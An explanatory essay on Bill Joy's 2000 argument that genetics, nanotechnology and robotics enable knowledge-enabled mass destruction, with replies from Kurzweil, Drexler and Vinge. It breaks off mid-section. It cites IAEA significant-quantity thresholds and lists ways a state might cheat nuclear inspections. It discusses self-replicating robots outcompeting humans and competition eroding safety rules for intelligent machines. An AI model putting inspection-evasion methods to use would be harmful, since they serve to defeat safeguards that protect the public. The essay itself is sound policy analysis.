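# Knowledge-enabled mass destruction: Bill Joy's 2000 argument, the replies to it, and the dispute over banning AI

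## Why nuclear weapons can be policed, and what seemed different in 2000

Knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) means mass destruction that individuals or small groups could cause with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. The term comes from the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy was writing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and he counted intelligent machines as part of robotics. He thought these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, and that people should therefore give up some of the research, which he called relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others replied that a broad ban would fail and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. Many of the arguments since 2023 about whether governments could ban advanced AI are similar.

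### Controlling the bomb through its ingredients

A nuclear weapon works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and one or more new neutrons, which split other nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important.

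Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes heavy industry. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and little more than one per cent heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two a little at a time, over many stages. Plutonium forms inside the uranium fuel of a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel. Both kinds of plant are expensive, need specialised equipment, and tend to leave traces that inspectors can detect in environmental samples.

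So governments restrict the plants and count the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has guidelines for the plants, which the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reproduced. Members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or to one in breach of its inspection agreement. (Under that treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain renounces nuclear weapons.)

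The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna does the counting, rather like an auditor. A plant's operator declares how much material was there at the start of a period, how much came in and how much went out. Inspectors compare what should remain with what they find, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways a state might try to cheat. It could replace fuel with dummy assemblies, borrow material from another site for the length of an inspection, or skim off small amounts over many months. Seals, cameras and short-notice visits are meant to make this difficult.

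The auditors also need to know how much missing material is too much. Their unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for losses in processing. The agency pairs these weights with estimates of how long it would take to turn each material into metal bomb components:

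| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds or scrap; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |
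| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the cheat has already built every facility and tested all the other parts of the weapon. They matter because inspectors need to detect a diversion before the bomb is finished. Someone who diverts plutonium metal could have weapon components in little more than a week, but someone who diverts ordinary reactor fuel still has months of enrichment to do, so inspectors can check that fuel less often.

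A significant quantity is neither the minimum for a bomb nor the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb, though people often describe it as one or the other (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect for plutonium about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting significant quantities by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg.

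If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a weapon and stay under the threshold. Coverage also has gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, but India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items and sites, and the five recognised nuclear powers only on selected facilities. Still, no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon, in large part because the material is hard to get. The dispute over thresholds is about kilograms of material, so it could not arise over a technology whose key ingredient was a set of instructions.

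### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in 2000

Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", both rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) to need neither rare materials nor large programmes, though the three technologies were at very different stages of development.

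Genetic engineering was already big business. Joy noted that US regulators had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and that more than half the world's soybeans and a third of its corn carried genes from other species. The public was uneasy about engineered food, but Joy had the narrower fear that someone would build a plague, on purpose or by accident.

Nanotechnology was mostly a prospect. The engineer Eric Drexler had described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which centered on the "assembler", a molecular machine that would build products atom by atom. Joy read the book in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology would not work any time soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. In the essay he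 called the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

In robotics, Joy could point to little more than the first pet robots, and he relied instead on a projection of computing power. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough to make an intelligent robot possible. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), a notice published on 17 March by the technology news site The Register, called the essay a landmark and well worth reading. But it expressed "considerable cynicism" about seeing a robotic world within a lifetime, citing the relative failure of AI up to then.

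### Self-replication and "gray goo"

Joy saw self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to copy itself, as the common feature of the three technologies. A bomb explodes only once, but a replicator that escapes keeps multiplying, so the harm need not depend on the size of the original effort. A person with one working copy doesn't need a factory.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's estimate of how fast a replicator built from assemblers could multiply. He assumed that it contained a billion atoms, a generous allowance, and could place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours would allow 36 doublings, producing about 69 billion machines. The swarm would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two if it did not run out of raw material, which Drexler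 said it would.

The frightening version uses the living world as raw material. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This became known as the gray goo problem. The name was meant to emphasize that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, not to describe colour or texture. Joy took the scenario seriously, writing that it could begin with "a simple laboratory accident".

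Specialists soon moved away from the idea that replicators would run wild by accident. In 2004 Drexler published a paper with Chris Phoenix arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Fixed machinery in something like a desktop factory would do the job, and would be inert outside it. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news release about the paper, adds that runaway replicators remain possible under the laws of physics. Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which concluded that a working goo would have to move about, protect itself from the environment, carry its own blueprints and computer, digest whatever it found, and build copies, all in one tiny package. Nobody would build all of that by mistake, but someone might conceivably design it on purpose, and that is the possibility that bears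 on KMD.

Assemblers were hypothetical in 2000 and still are, so Joy's 20-year forecast has failed. But work on the underlying chemistry has made real progress, some of it very recent. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and built short carbon chains step by step. They used a form of scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and manipulate single atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reports both adding carbon to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the 2004 book on replicators, have contributed to this line of experiments. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account, states clearly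 that these experiments do not amount to an assembler.

Building with individual molecules is still far slower than Drexler imagined for his replicator. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained to position individual molecules. Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026) reports that the system spent more than 25 hours moving them one at a time to make a single structure. In 25 hours, Drexler's replicator would have placed 90 billion atoms. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) places assemblers at a later stage than present laboratory demonstrations. They would have to position atoms to within about a tenth of a nanometre, and "significant power and control issues" would have to be solved first.

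Of Joy's three technologies, only genetics had working physical replicators in 2000, because cells and viruses already copy themselves. Computer programs also copied themselves, but Joy thought they could do only minor damage, such as disabling a machine or taking down a network.

### How the essay came about, and who liked it

The essay drew attention partly because Joy was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a leading computer maker. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design several of Sun's microprocessors, and worked on the ideas behind the Java programming language, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone who disliked technology.

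Joy traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He and Kurzweil were speaking at the Telecosm technology conference, and Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, and hearing it from an inventor he respected shook him. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Joy found a passage about humans drifting into dependence on machines until they could no longer switch them off. The passage troubled him more when he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous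 but saw some merit in the reasoning.

*Wired* ran the essay in its April 2000 issue. Manifest Technology, a technology website, noted that people had compared it to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and that Joy then spoke or wrote about the subject at least once a week. The July issue carried about ten pages of replies from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post of 14 June, judged most of them generally favourable. This disappointed the poster, who had expected *Wired*'s readers to attack the essay as harshly as members of the list had. The poster therefore had little reason to exaggerate the praise, and the judgement is probably about right, though the magazine's editors presumably chose which letters to print. Much of the praise was for raising the matter at all, which does not imply agreement that research should be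 given up.

### One premise, two conclusions

Kurzweil was among the 85. He wrote that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress and took its dangers seriously, but differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broadly to define what people should give up. His courteous account understated their disagreement.

Joy wrote that uranium and plutonium need mining and refining, whereas ideas "can be freely copied" and cannot be taken back once they are out. Inspectors can recover a stolen kilogram of plutonium but not a published method, so control, he reasoned, has to come before the discovery, which means not doing some of the research. Kurzweil replied that if responsible people abandon a broad field, the work continues underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and terrorists end up with the expertise. Freitas and Merkle made the same case about nanotechnology,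 and added that a ban would mainly hold back the people who might otherwise develop defences.

The critics' argument that work would go underground depends on Joy's own premise. Work can go underground only if it requires no rare material and no conspicuous plant, which is what Joy said was new about GNR. If he was right, a dangerous discovery is very hard to contain, so he concluded that research must stop early. For the same reason, a ban on making the discovery is very hard to enforce, and his critics concluded that nobody can stop the research.

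We cannot choose between them by logic alone, because both difficulties can be real at once. The choice depends on how far the premise is true for pathogens and AI, as well as for imaginary nanomachines, and on what has happened when governments or scientists tried to restrain a technology.

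## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

Joy's essay does not lay out its argument in steps. It wanders from the hotel bar to *Star Trek*, the Manhattan Project and his grandmother's dislike of antibiotics, and the premises turn up along the way. In order, Joy's argument runs like this:

1. Rare materials, guarded information and the need for large programmes kept mass destruction in the hands of states.
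2. GNR removes these barriers, so individuals and small groups can cause mass destruction once the knowledge exists.
3. Self-replication multiplies the harm from a single release, deliberate or accidental.
4. Companies are developing GNR for profit, whereas government laboratories developed the older weapons. Competition drives the work on, and nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
5. Ideas copy freely, and nobody can take them back.
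6. Defensive shields would come too late and be dangerous in themselves, and escape into space would leave most people behind.
7. People should therefore limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge before anyone has it.

### What the conclusion rests on

Joy's comparison with nuclear weapons explains why the danger is new, but his conclusion that dangerous research should be given up doesn't depend on it. That conclusion rests mainly on the claims that individuals will be able to use the knowledge, that nobody can withdraw it, and that no defence will stop what they build. If all three are true, the only time to act is before the discovery. If one is false, a milder policy might be enough. If the work needed large laboratories, a government could license them. If it could suppress a discovery that proved dangerous, it could wait until then to act. If vaccines would arrive in time, it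 could fund those instead.

Joy also had to believe that the risk outweighs what people would lose by giving up the research, and he admitted that the loss would be considerable. He thought genetic engineering might soon treat most diseases, and he approved of golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A. He cited other people's estimates of the risk and offered none of his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both figures are educated guesses. Joy later became less gloomy. When Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, asked him whether humans would survive the next hundred years, he answered that he did not expect extinction this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". Harm short of extinction could still justify giving up some research, but not as much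 as extinction would.

The boldest premise is that knowledge alone will be enough, and Joy had been more careful about it a few months earlier. Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, said only that the new technologies were "much more likely" to be small, portable and usable by small groups. (This was a talk from October 1999, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could not print until *Wired* had run the longer version.)

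In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Walker asked Joy to explain why he went further. Joy conceded that genetic engineers still had to do laboratory experiments, but said that biologists dreamed of doing the engineering on computers. He argued that as a field becomes computational, the barrier to entry gets very low and finally "disappears completely". His premise is therefore a forecast that biology will become something like programming. Joy did not think this had happened by 2000, although the essay's wording suggests that it nearly had.

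Joy also treated two dangers as one, though they call for different remedies. One is a malicious individual, like the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who releases a disease to avenge his murdered family. The other is an accident. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous outcome.

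Joy's argument about accidents holds even if knowledge alone is not enough to build a plague, because a company with a huge laboratory and scarce ingredients could still release a self-replicating organism by mistake. But it is a weaker case for relinquishment, because governments have ways of making companies careful. A company can be located, has money to lose, and employs people who might report it. Joy needs the threat from malicious individuals to show that only giving up the research would be enough.

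His evidence that researchers won't stop by themselves came from the Manhattan Project. The physicists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945 that reason disappeared, and some of them thought the work should perhaps stop. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for going on, on the grounds that the United Nations should know about atomic weapons when it was founded. Joy found this a bit strange and thought momentum a likelier explanation, since the first test was almost ready. The physicists had also worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, and they went ahead. (Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility, says he later ruled it out entirely.)

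The example shows that able and conscientious people can keep working after their original reason for the work has gone, though it is only one case, from a wartime army project under extreme pressure. Joy thought commercial research would be harder to stop, because no surrender would ever remove the motive. He also expected less warning. The last step to the bomb was large and hard, but he thought the breakthrough to self-replication could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had.

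### Stopping the discovery, not the copying

The essay is urgent because it claims that nobody can take back an idea once it is known. Joy's critics saw that the same claim makes a ban hard to enforce.

Joy's best answer to this difficulty is in his explanation of why the United States gave up biological weapons. He wrote that creating them would have taken "an enormous effort", but that rogue nations and terrorists could then have copied them easily. If GNR technologies are also hard to invent and easy to copy, relinquishment only has to cover the few teams able to invent them, and those teams have employers, laboratories and budgets. The essay's wording fits this reading, because Joy wrote that knowledge alone would enable the *use* of these technologies and did not say that one person could invent them.

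On this reading, the warning that a ban would drive research underground is somewhat weaker, because people in hiding would have to do the expensive work of discovery themselves. But that advantage would not last long if Joy was right that biology is becoming computational, because discovery would get cheap too and relinquishment would become harder to enforce every year. He seems to have seen this, since he wrote that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

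A more basic problem is that Joy never named the research he wanted to stop. He wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge", and thought people might work out what to relinquish once they had agreed on what they wanted and where they were headed. Such agreement would be hard to reach, and a ban has to specify what it prohibits. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, remarked that Joy had little practical to offer beyond relinquishment itself.

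Joy more or less admitted this in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired* (Reiss, 2003). He said that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. He had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay and wished it had received more attention.

### The enforcement plan

The essay briefly outlines a plan near the end. Joy called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. Inspectors would check physical sites and also work in cyberspace. Companies would have to show outsiders things they normally keep secret, so he proposed new protections for their intellectual property. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

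Joy argued that the difficulty of verifying a ban is proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Verification was fairly easy for nuclear weapons because commercial and military uses were reasonably separable, tests were hard to hide, and instruments could easily measure radioactivity. He wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

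His own rule is therefore a strong argument against his plan. A company that designs a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells uses much the same equipment and skills as someone who designs a harmful one. An inspector would have to work out what the researchers intended by reading and understanding their notebooks and files. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate, so there was no working model to expand. When Joy called the problem "not an unsolvable" one, he was expressing hope more than reporting a finding.

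The other part of the plan relied on conscience. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if they suffered badly for it. He was following Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. After Joy repeated the idea at a conference in Maine, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that the Institute for Social Invention, a group in London, had already drafted such an oath for scientists, engineers and executives.

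An oath might do some good among the professionals whose discoveries the vengeful biologist would copy, though it will not restrain the biologist. Whistleblowers can also report what an inspector would miss. The oath therefore makes most sense as part of an effort to prevent dangerous discoveries from being made. Even then, it works only if nearly everyone keeps it, because one published paper is enough to spread the idea.

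Joy saw that his argument raised a problem for free speech. In a talk at Harvard in May 2000, reported by Castillo in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, Joy said that the law would need a sharper line between speech and weapons once computer code became a weapon. "We may have to amend the Constitution," he added. He did not propose a body to oversee technology.

By 2003 Joy had moved away from state enforcement. He told Reiss that he was not asking the government to do it, that centralised strategies do not work, and that scientific communities had to police themselves. When asked what would make scientists accept this, he answered "Catastrophe," though he had previously argued for acting before the first disaster.

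### Software as a nuisance, robots as the danger

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew how programs could multiply out of control, but his essay dismissed this as a nuisance. He sounded more worried at Harvard, where he spoke just after the "I Love You" virus had hit computers around the world. He said someone might soon distribute "a self-propagating bomb" just as easily. But he was using the virus to illustrate ease of distribution, and Castillo noted that Joy did not specifically describe how knowledge itself would work as a weapon. Three years later, he hoped nobody would release a computer virus that erases people's disk drives, which would be very unpleasant but would not be mass destruction.

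In robotics, Joy feared intelligent machines that could build more of themselves. Once one such robot existed, he thought, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He took the likely result from Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. Most of those marsupials died out after the isthmus of Panama rose and slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north. Even if the robots never attacked anyone, their industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support humans.

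This fits the idea of KMD rather badly. The harm comes from the success of a whole economy and requires no malicious individual. It also requires computers far more powerful than those of 2000, and making chips takes large factories. Joy assumed that such machines would be mass-produced by 2030, so that anyone could buy one.

Joy did not make the now common argument that nobody can contain AI because it is software, which anyone can copy. His essay contains the premises for it, above all that ideas copy freely and cannot be recalled, but other writers combined them. The essay does discuss programs that copy themselves, but the only intelligent self-copying things in it are robots.

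### How the forecasts turned out

Joy attached dates to four of his expectations, and two of the dates have passed.

| Forecast in the essay | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics made from single molecules matures and becomes "enormously lucrative" | About 2010 | Wrong: commercial processors still use silicon transistors |
| The enabling breakthrough to assemblers | About 2020 | Wrong: assemblers are still hypothetical |
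| Computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000, in quantity | 2030 | Not yet due, but Joy had lowered his own expectations by 2003 |
| Enough computing power to make an intelligent robot possible | 2030 | Not yet due; AI software is far ahead of robot bodies |

The first failure probably contributed to the second. Joy had expected profits from molecular electronics to bring investment into the rest of nanotechnology, but those profits never came.

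The millionfold forecast extended Moore's law, which Castillo gave as a doubling every 18 months. Thirty years contain 20 such doublings, which multiply to a factor of 1,048,576. Until 1999, Joy had thought the trend might last only until about 2010, when silicon would begin to reach physical limits. Molecular electronics was supposed to continue the trend after that.

In 2003 Joy told Reiss that conventional silicon could improve by about another factor of 100, and that Moore's law might end around 2014. With the fourfold gain due between 2000 and 2003, the total is about 400. Joy hoped that faster algorithms would contribute another factor of ten, which would raise the total to about 4,000, far short of the millionfold gain on which his date for intelligent robots depended. In the same interview he said that he stood by everything he had written, but it is hard to see how he could stand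 by that date.

The 2030 date may still prove to be Joy's best forecast. In his 1999 talk he had said only that people might create superior artificial intelligences within the next century, so 2030 was a bold date to print a few months later. General-purpose AI programs now write software and prove theorems, and the doubts The Register expressed about AI in 2000 look much weaker than they did. But no robot can yet build a copy of itself, and the AI programs run on silicon.

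The failed forecasts undercut Joy's warning about gray goo, which requires assemblers, but not his case about disease. Even in 2000, he told his Harvard audience that engineered pathogens were the most immediate threat.

### What Joy did afterwards

Joy kept lecturing through 2000, including at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that October, and started a book. He left Sun in September 2003. By then, he told Reiss, he had written two manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second set out remedies, but he admitted, to his credit, that he was not satisfied with them. The most prominent advocate of relinquishment had tried for three years to say how it would work and had not convinced himself.

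Joy kept looking for remedies short of a ban. Heron, in *Bill Joy in NYT*, summarised a *New York Times Magazine* article in which Joy proposed requiring businesses to insure against catastrophe if they do research their peers consider risky. He also proposed giving guilds of scientists the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. Joy told Huang that actuaries would price the risk, dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. He described the insurance idea as less regulation and more accountability.

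Insurance works for careless companies but not for malicious individuals, who would not buy it. It also fails for the largest accidents, because no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. David Forrest, who wrote on the regulation of nanotechnology, had made this point, and Joy's essay had already cited it in a note. Joy concluded at the time that only government regulation was left, and he did not find this comforting.

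Joy became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. That year he and Kurzweil objected to the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. Early in 2006 the firm announced $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, starting with bird flu. Joy told Huang that preparedness still required several antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid diagnosis and vaccines that factories could make quickly.

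By 2006 Joy, who had earlier dismissed defensive shields, had come to accept defence as a supplement to restraint. In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a TED conference talk that February, he argued that society must limit individuals' access to "pandemic power" but also needed sensible defences, because no limit would stop every crazy person. He did not think he had changed sides. In another passage from the talk, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he denied that more technology could solve a problem with the management of technology. He had also narrowed what he wanted to restrain, from whole lines of research to things like publishing the gene sequences of pathogens.

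Joy then spent most of his time on clean energy, and stayed at Kleiner Perkins until 2014, according to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?*. He said little in public about AI, and his clearest statement came in a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy, reproduced in Afflictor's *Bill Joy*. Joy said that the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it can be contagious, and that gene editing with CRISPR was "almost shockingly powerful". He also saw clear dangers in AI. "I don't know how to slow the thing down," he said, so he had decided to create useful things instead of trying to prevent harmful ones. More recently he has invested in AI. CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, which announces a talk he gave to computer science entrepreneurs at Berkeley, lists him as an investor in Nodra.AI.

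## Ray Kurzweil's case for narrow limits and better defences

Kurzweil agreed with most of Joy's essay. The trade magazine *Interactive Week* published his reply, *Promise and Peril*, in October 2000 (Kurzweil, 2000). In it, he wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He also expected self-replicating nanomachines, though probably not for more than twenty years, followed by robots that might not stay friendly. He said he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought these technologies impossible.

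One of the doubters was Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, both men rejected relinquishment, but Dertouzos did so because he thought nobody could forecast technology well enough to justify it. He also took comfort in the idea that the ratio of good to evil uses of technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which hardly changes. That is reassuring only if the harm one person can do also stays about the same, and Kurzweil, like Joy, expected it to grow.

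His confidence came from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially. He thought the rate of progress was doubling about every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (If the first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and so on, ten decades come to 20,460.) This is an extrapolation, and it has been a poor guide to nanotechnology. He told Dertouzos that specialists expected self-replicating nanomachines in the 2020s, if not sooner, but nobody is close to building one.

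Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. A society could give up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted; a whole field, such as nanotechnology; or only particular dangerous designs and practices, while the rest of the field continues. Kurzweil accepted only the last, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. He took Joy to be asking for bans on whole fields, which was a fair reading, though Joy had been too vague for anyone to be sure.

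### Four arguments against banning a field

Kurzweil's first argument is that the benefits and the dangers come from the same research. He quoted a long passage from an unnamed "observer" and then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. In the passage, Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system. Medicine needs chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and a rich society to pay for the equipment, so nobody can keep the good parts and get rid of the bad. Kaczynski concluded that the whole system should be eliminated. Kurzweil accepted the premise but thought the benefits outweighed the dangers.

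Taken literally, this would rule out Kurzweil's own policy too, because fine-grained relinquishment tries to throw out the bad parts. He needs the weaker claim that good and bad uses are entangled across a field, but some dangerous designs within it can be given up separately. This is plausible for a nanomachine that can replicate in the natural environment, since no doctor or manufacturer needs one. It is less plausible for viruses, because the skills needed to make a gene therapy can also be used to make a weapon.

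He then asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. This is a powerful argument against banning genetic engineering, but it shows only that a ban would do harm, which has to be weighed against the risk. The benefits alone can't settle the question, because Kurzweil himself rated humanity's chance of survival as merely better than even.

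Kurzweil's argument from competition is that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", because those who stopped would lose to their competitors. If everyone stopped, they would all forgo the gains but nobody would fall behind, so "suicide" applies only to a country that stops alone. The competition Kurzweil describes would still make a ban hard to agree on and tempting to break.

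Finally, Kurzweil argues that a ban would drive research underground, the warning Joy's critics repeated most. He says the work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", that worse people would do it, and that everyone else would lose the knowledge needed to respond.

The claim that a ban would drive research underground fits awkwardly with the argument from competition. If companies develop nanotechnology because it is hugely profitable, a ban removes much of the motive, since a secret laboratory can't advertise, raise money on the stock market or sell to hospitals. The people still working on it would be those who wanted a weapon, with far less money and fewer colleagues. Kurzweil did not discuss how much this would slow them down, and he gave no example of a ban that had driven research underground.

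### Drexler in 1986 and Vinge in 1993

The claim that nobody can stop such research long predates Joy's essay. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler considered what a well-meaning government should do if it were about to build the first assembler. It could keep its replicators in sealed laboratories. It could give the public "limited assemblers", which would make houses and toothbrushes but not weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. It could also destroy the records of how it made its first crude assemblers, so that everyone else would have to start from scratch.

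Drexler thought these measures would only buy time, because the desire for power would drive other groups to keep trying until they succeeded. Stopping them indefinitely would take "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale", which he considered about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent. He also doubted that people would stay vigilant forever.

But Drexler thought the first country to build assemblers would gain an overwhelming military lead and would probably use it to stop its opponents from catching up, so outlaws would not end up with all the expertise. Anyone still working on dangerous replicators would have only the resources they could gather in secret, and would face a government with much better technology. This is more hopeful than Kurzweil's view, at least for those who trust the winning country. But it assumes that a country has already built assemblers, so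 it doesn't support giving up their development.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied a similar argument to AI. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

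Vinge was thinking of rival companies and armies when he wrote of "someone else", and these need not work in secret. His argument would be much weaker if all the main rivals kept to an agreement, but he assumed, without arguing the point, that they wouldn't.

One of Vinge's arguments also counts against narrow limits. Drexler had hoped to confine intelligent machines or build rules into them. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Similarly, anyone who leaves out a safety feature that adds expense or reduces performance gains an advantage. Narrow limits are therefore most likely to last when they add almost no expense and barely reduce performance.

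### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil's main example of a narrow limit came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Twelve people, including Drexler and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, drafted its guidelines for developing the technology at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000, weeks after his essay appeared, and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June.

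The central rule in the Foresight Institute text is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It permits replicators inside a factory or a sealed laboratory, and other rules are meant to keep them there. Engineers should make a device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, and should program it to stop working after a certain date. If the device carries its own blueprint, they should encrypt the blueprint so that a single copying error scrambles all of it. A bacterium with a copying error sometimes survives and passes the change on, but a faulty copy of the device would fail, so the machines could not evolve.

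The guidelines were voluntary. The drafters hoped that insurers would charge lower premiums to firms that followed them, and that firms would refuse to share technology with those that didn't. They thought inspections and legal penalties might come later, but they endorsed no treaty. Their model was the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering, under which privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review.

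The guidelines had little support. Freitas and Merkle report that the first company to back them was Zyvex, where both men worked and where Kurzweil later sat on the board, so its endorsement was hardly independent. In 2003 Kurzweil and Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The House then passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, including their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Jacobstein, who had led the revisions of the guidelines, conceded in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

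### Merkle's Broadcast Architecture

Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Living cells carry theirs as DNA, and Drexler's original assembler would have carried a complete set of plans too. Merkle proposed a "Broadcast Architecture" that separates the plans from the machinery:

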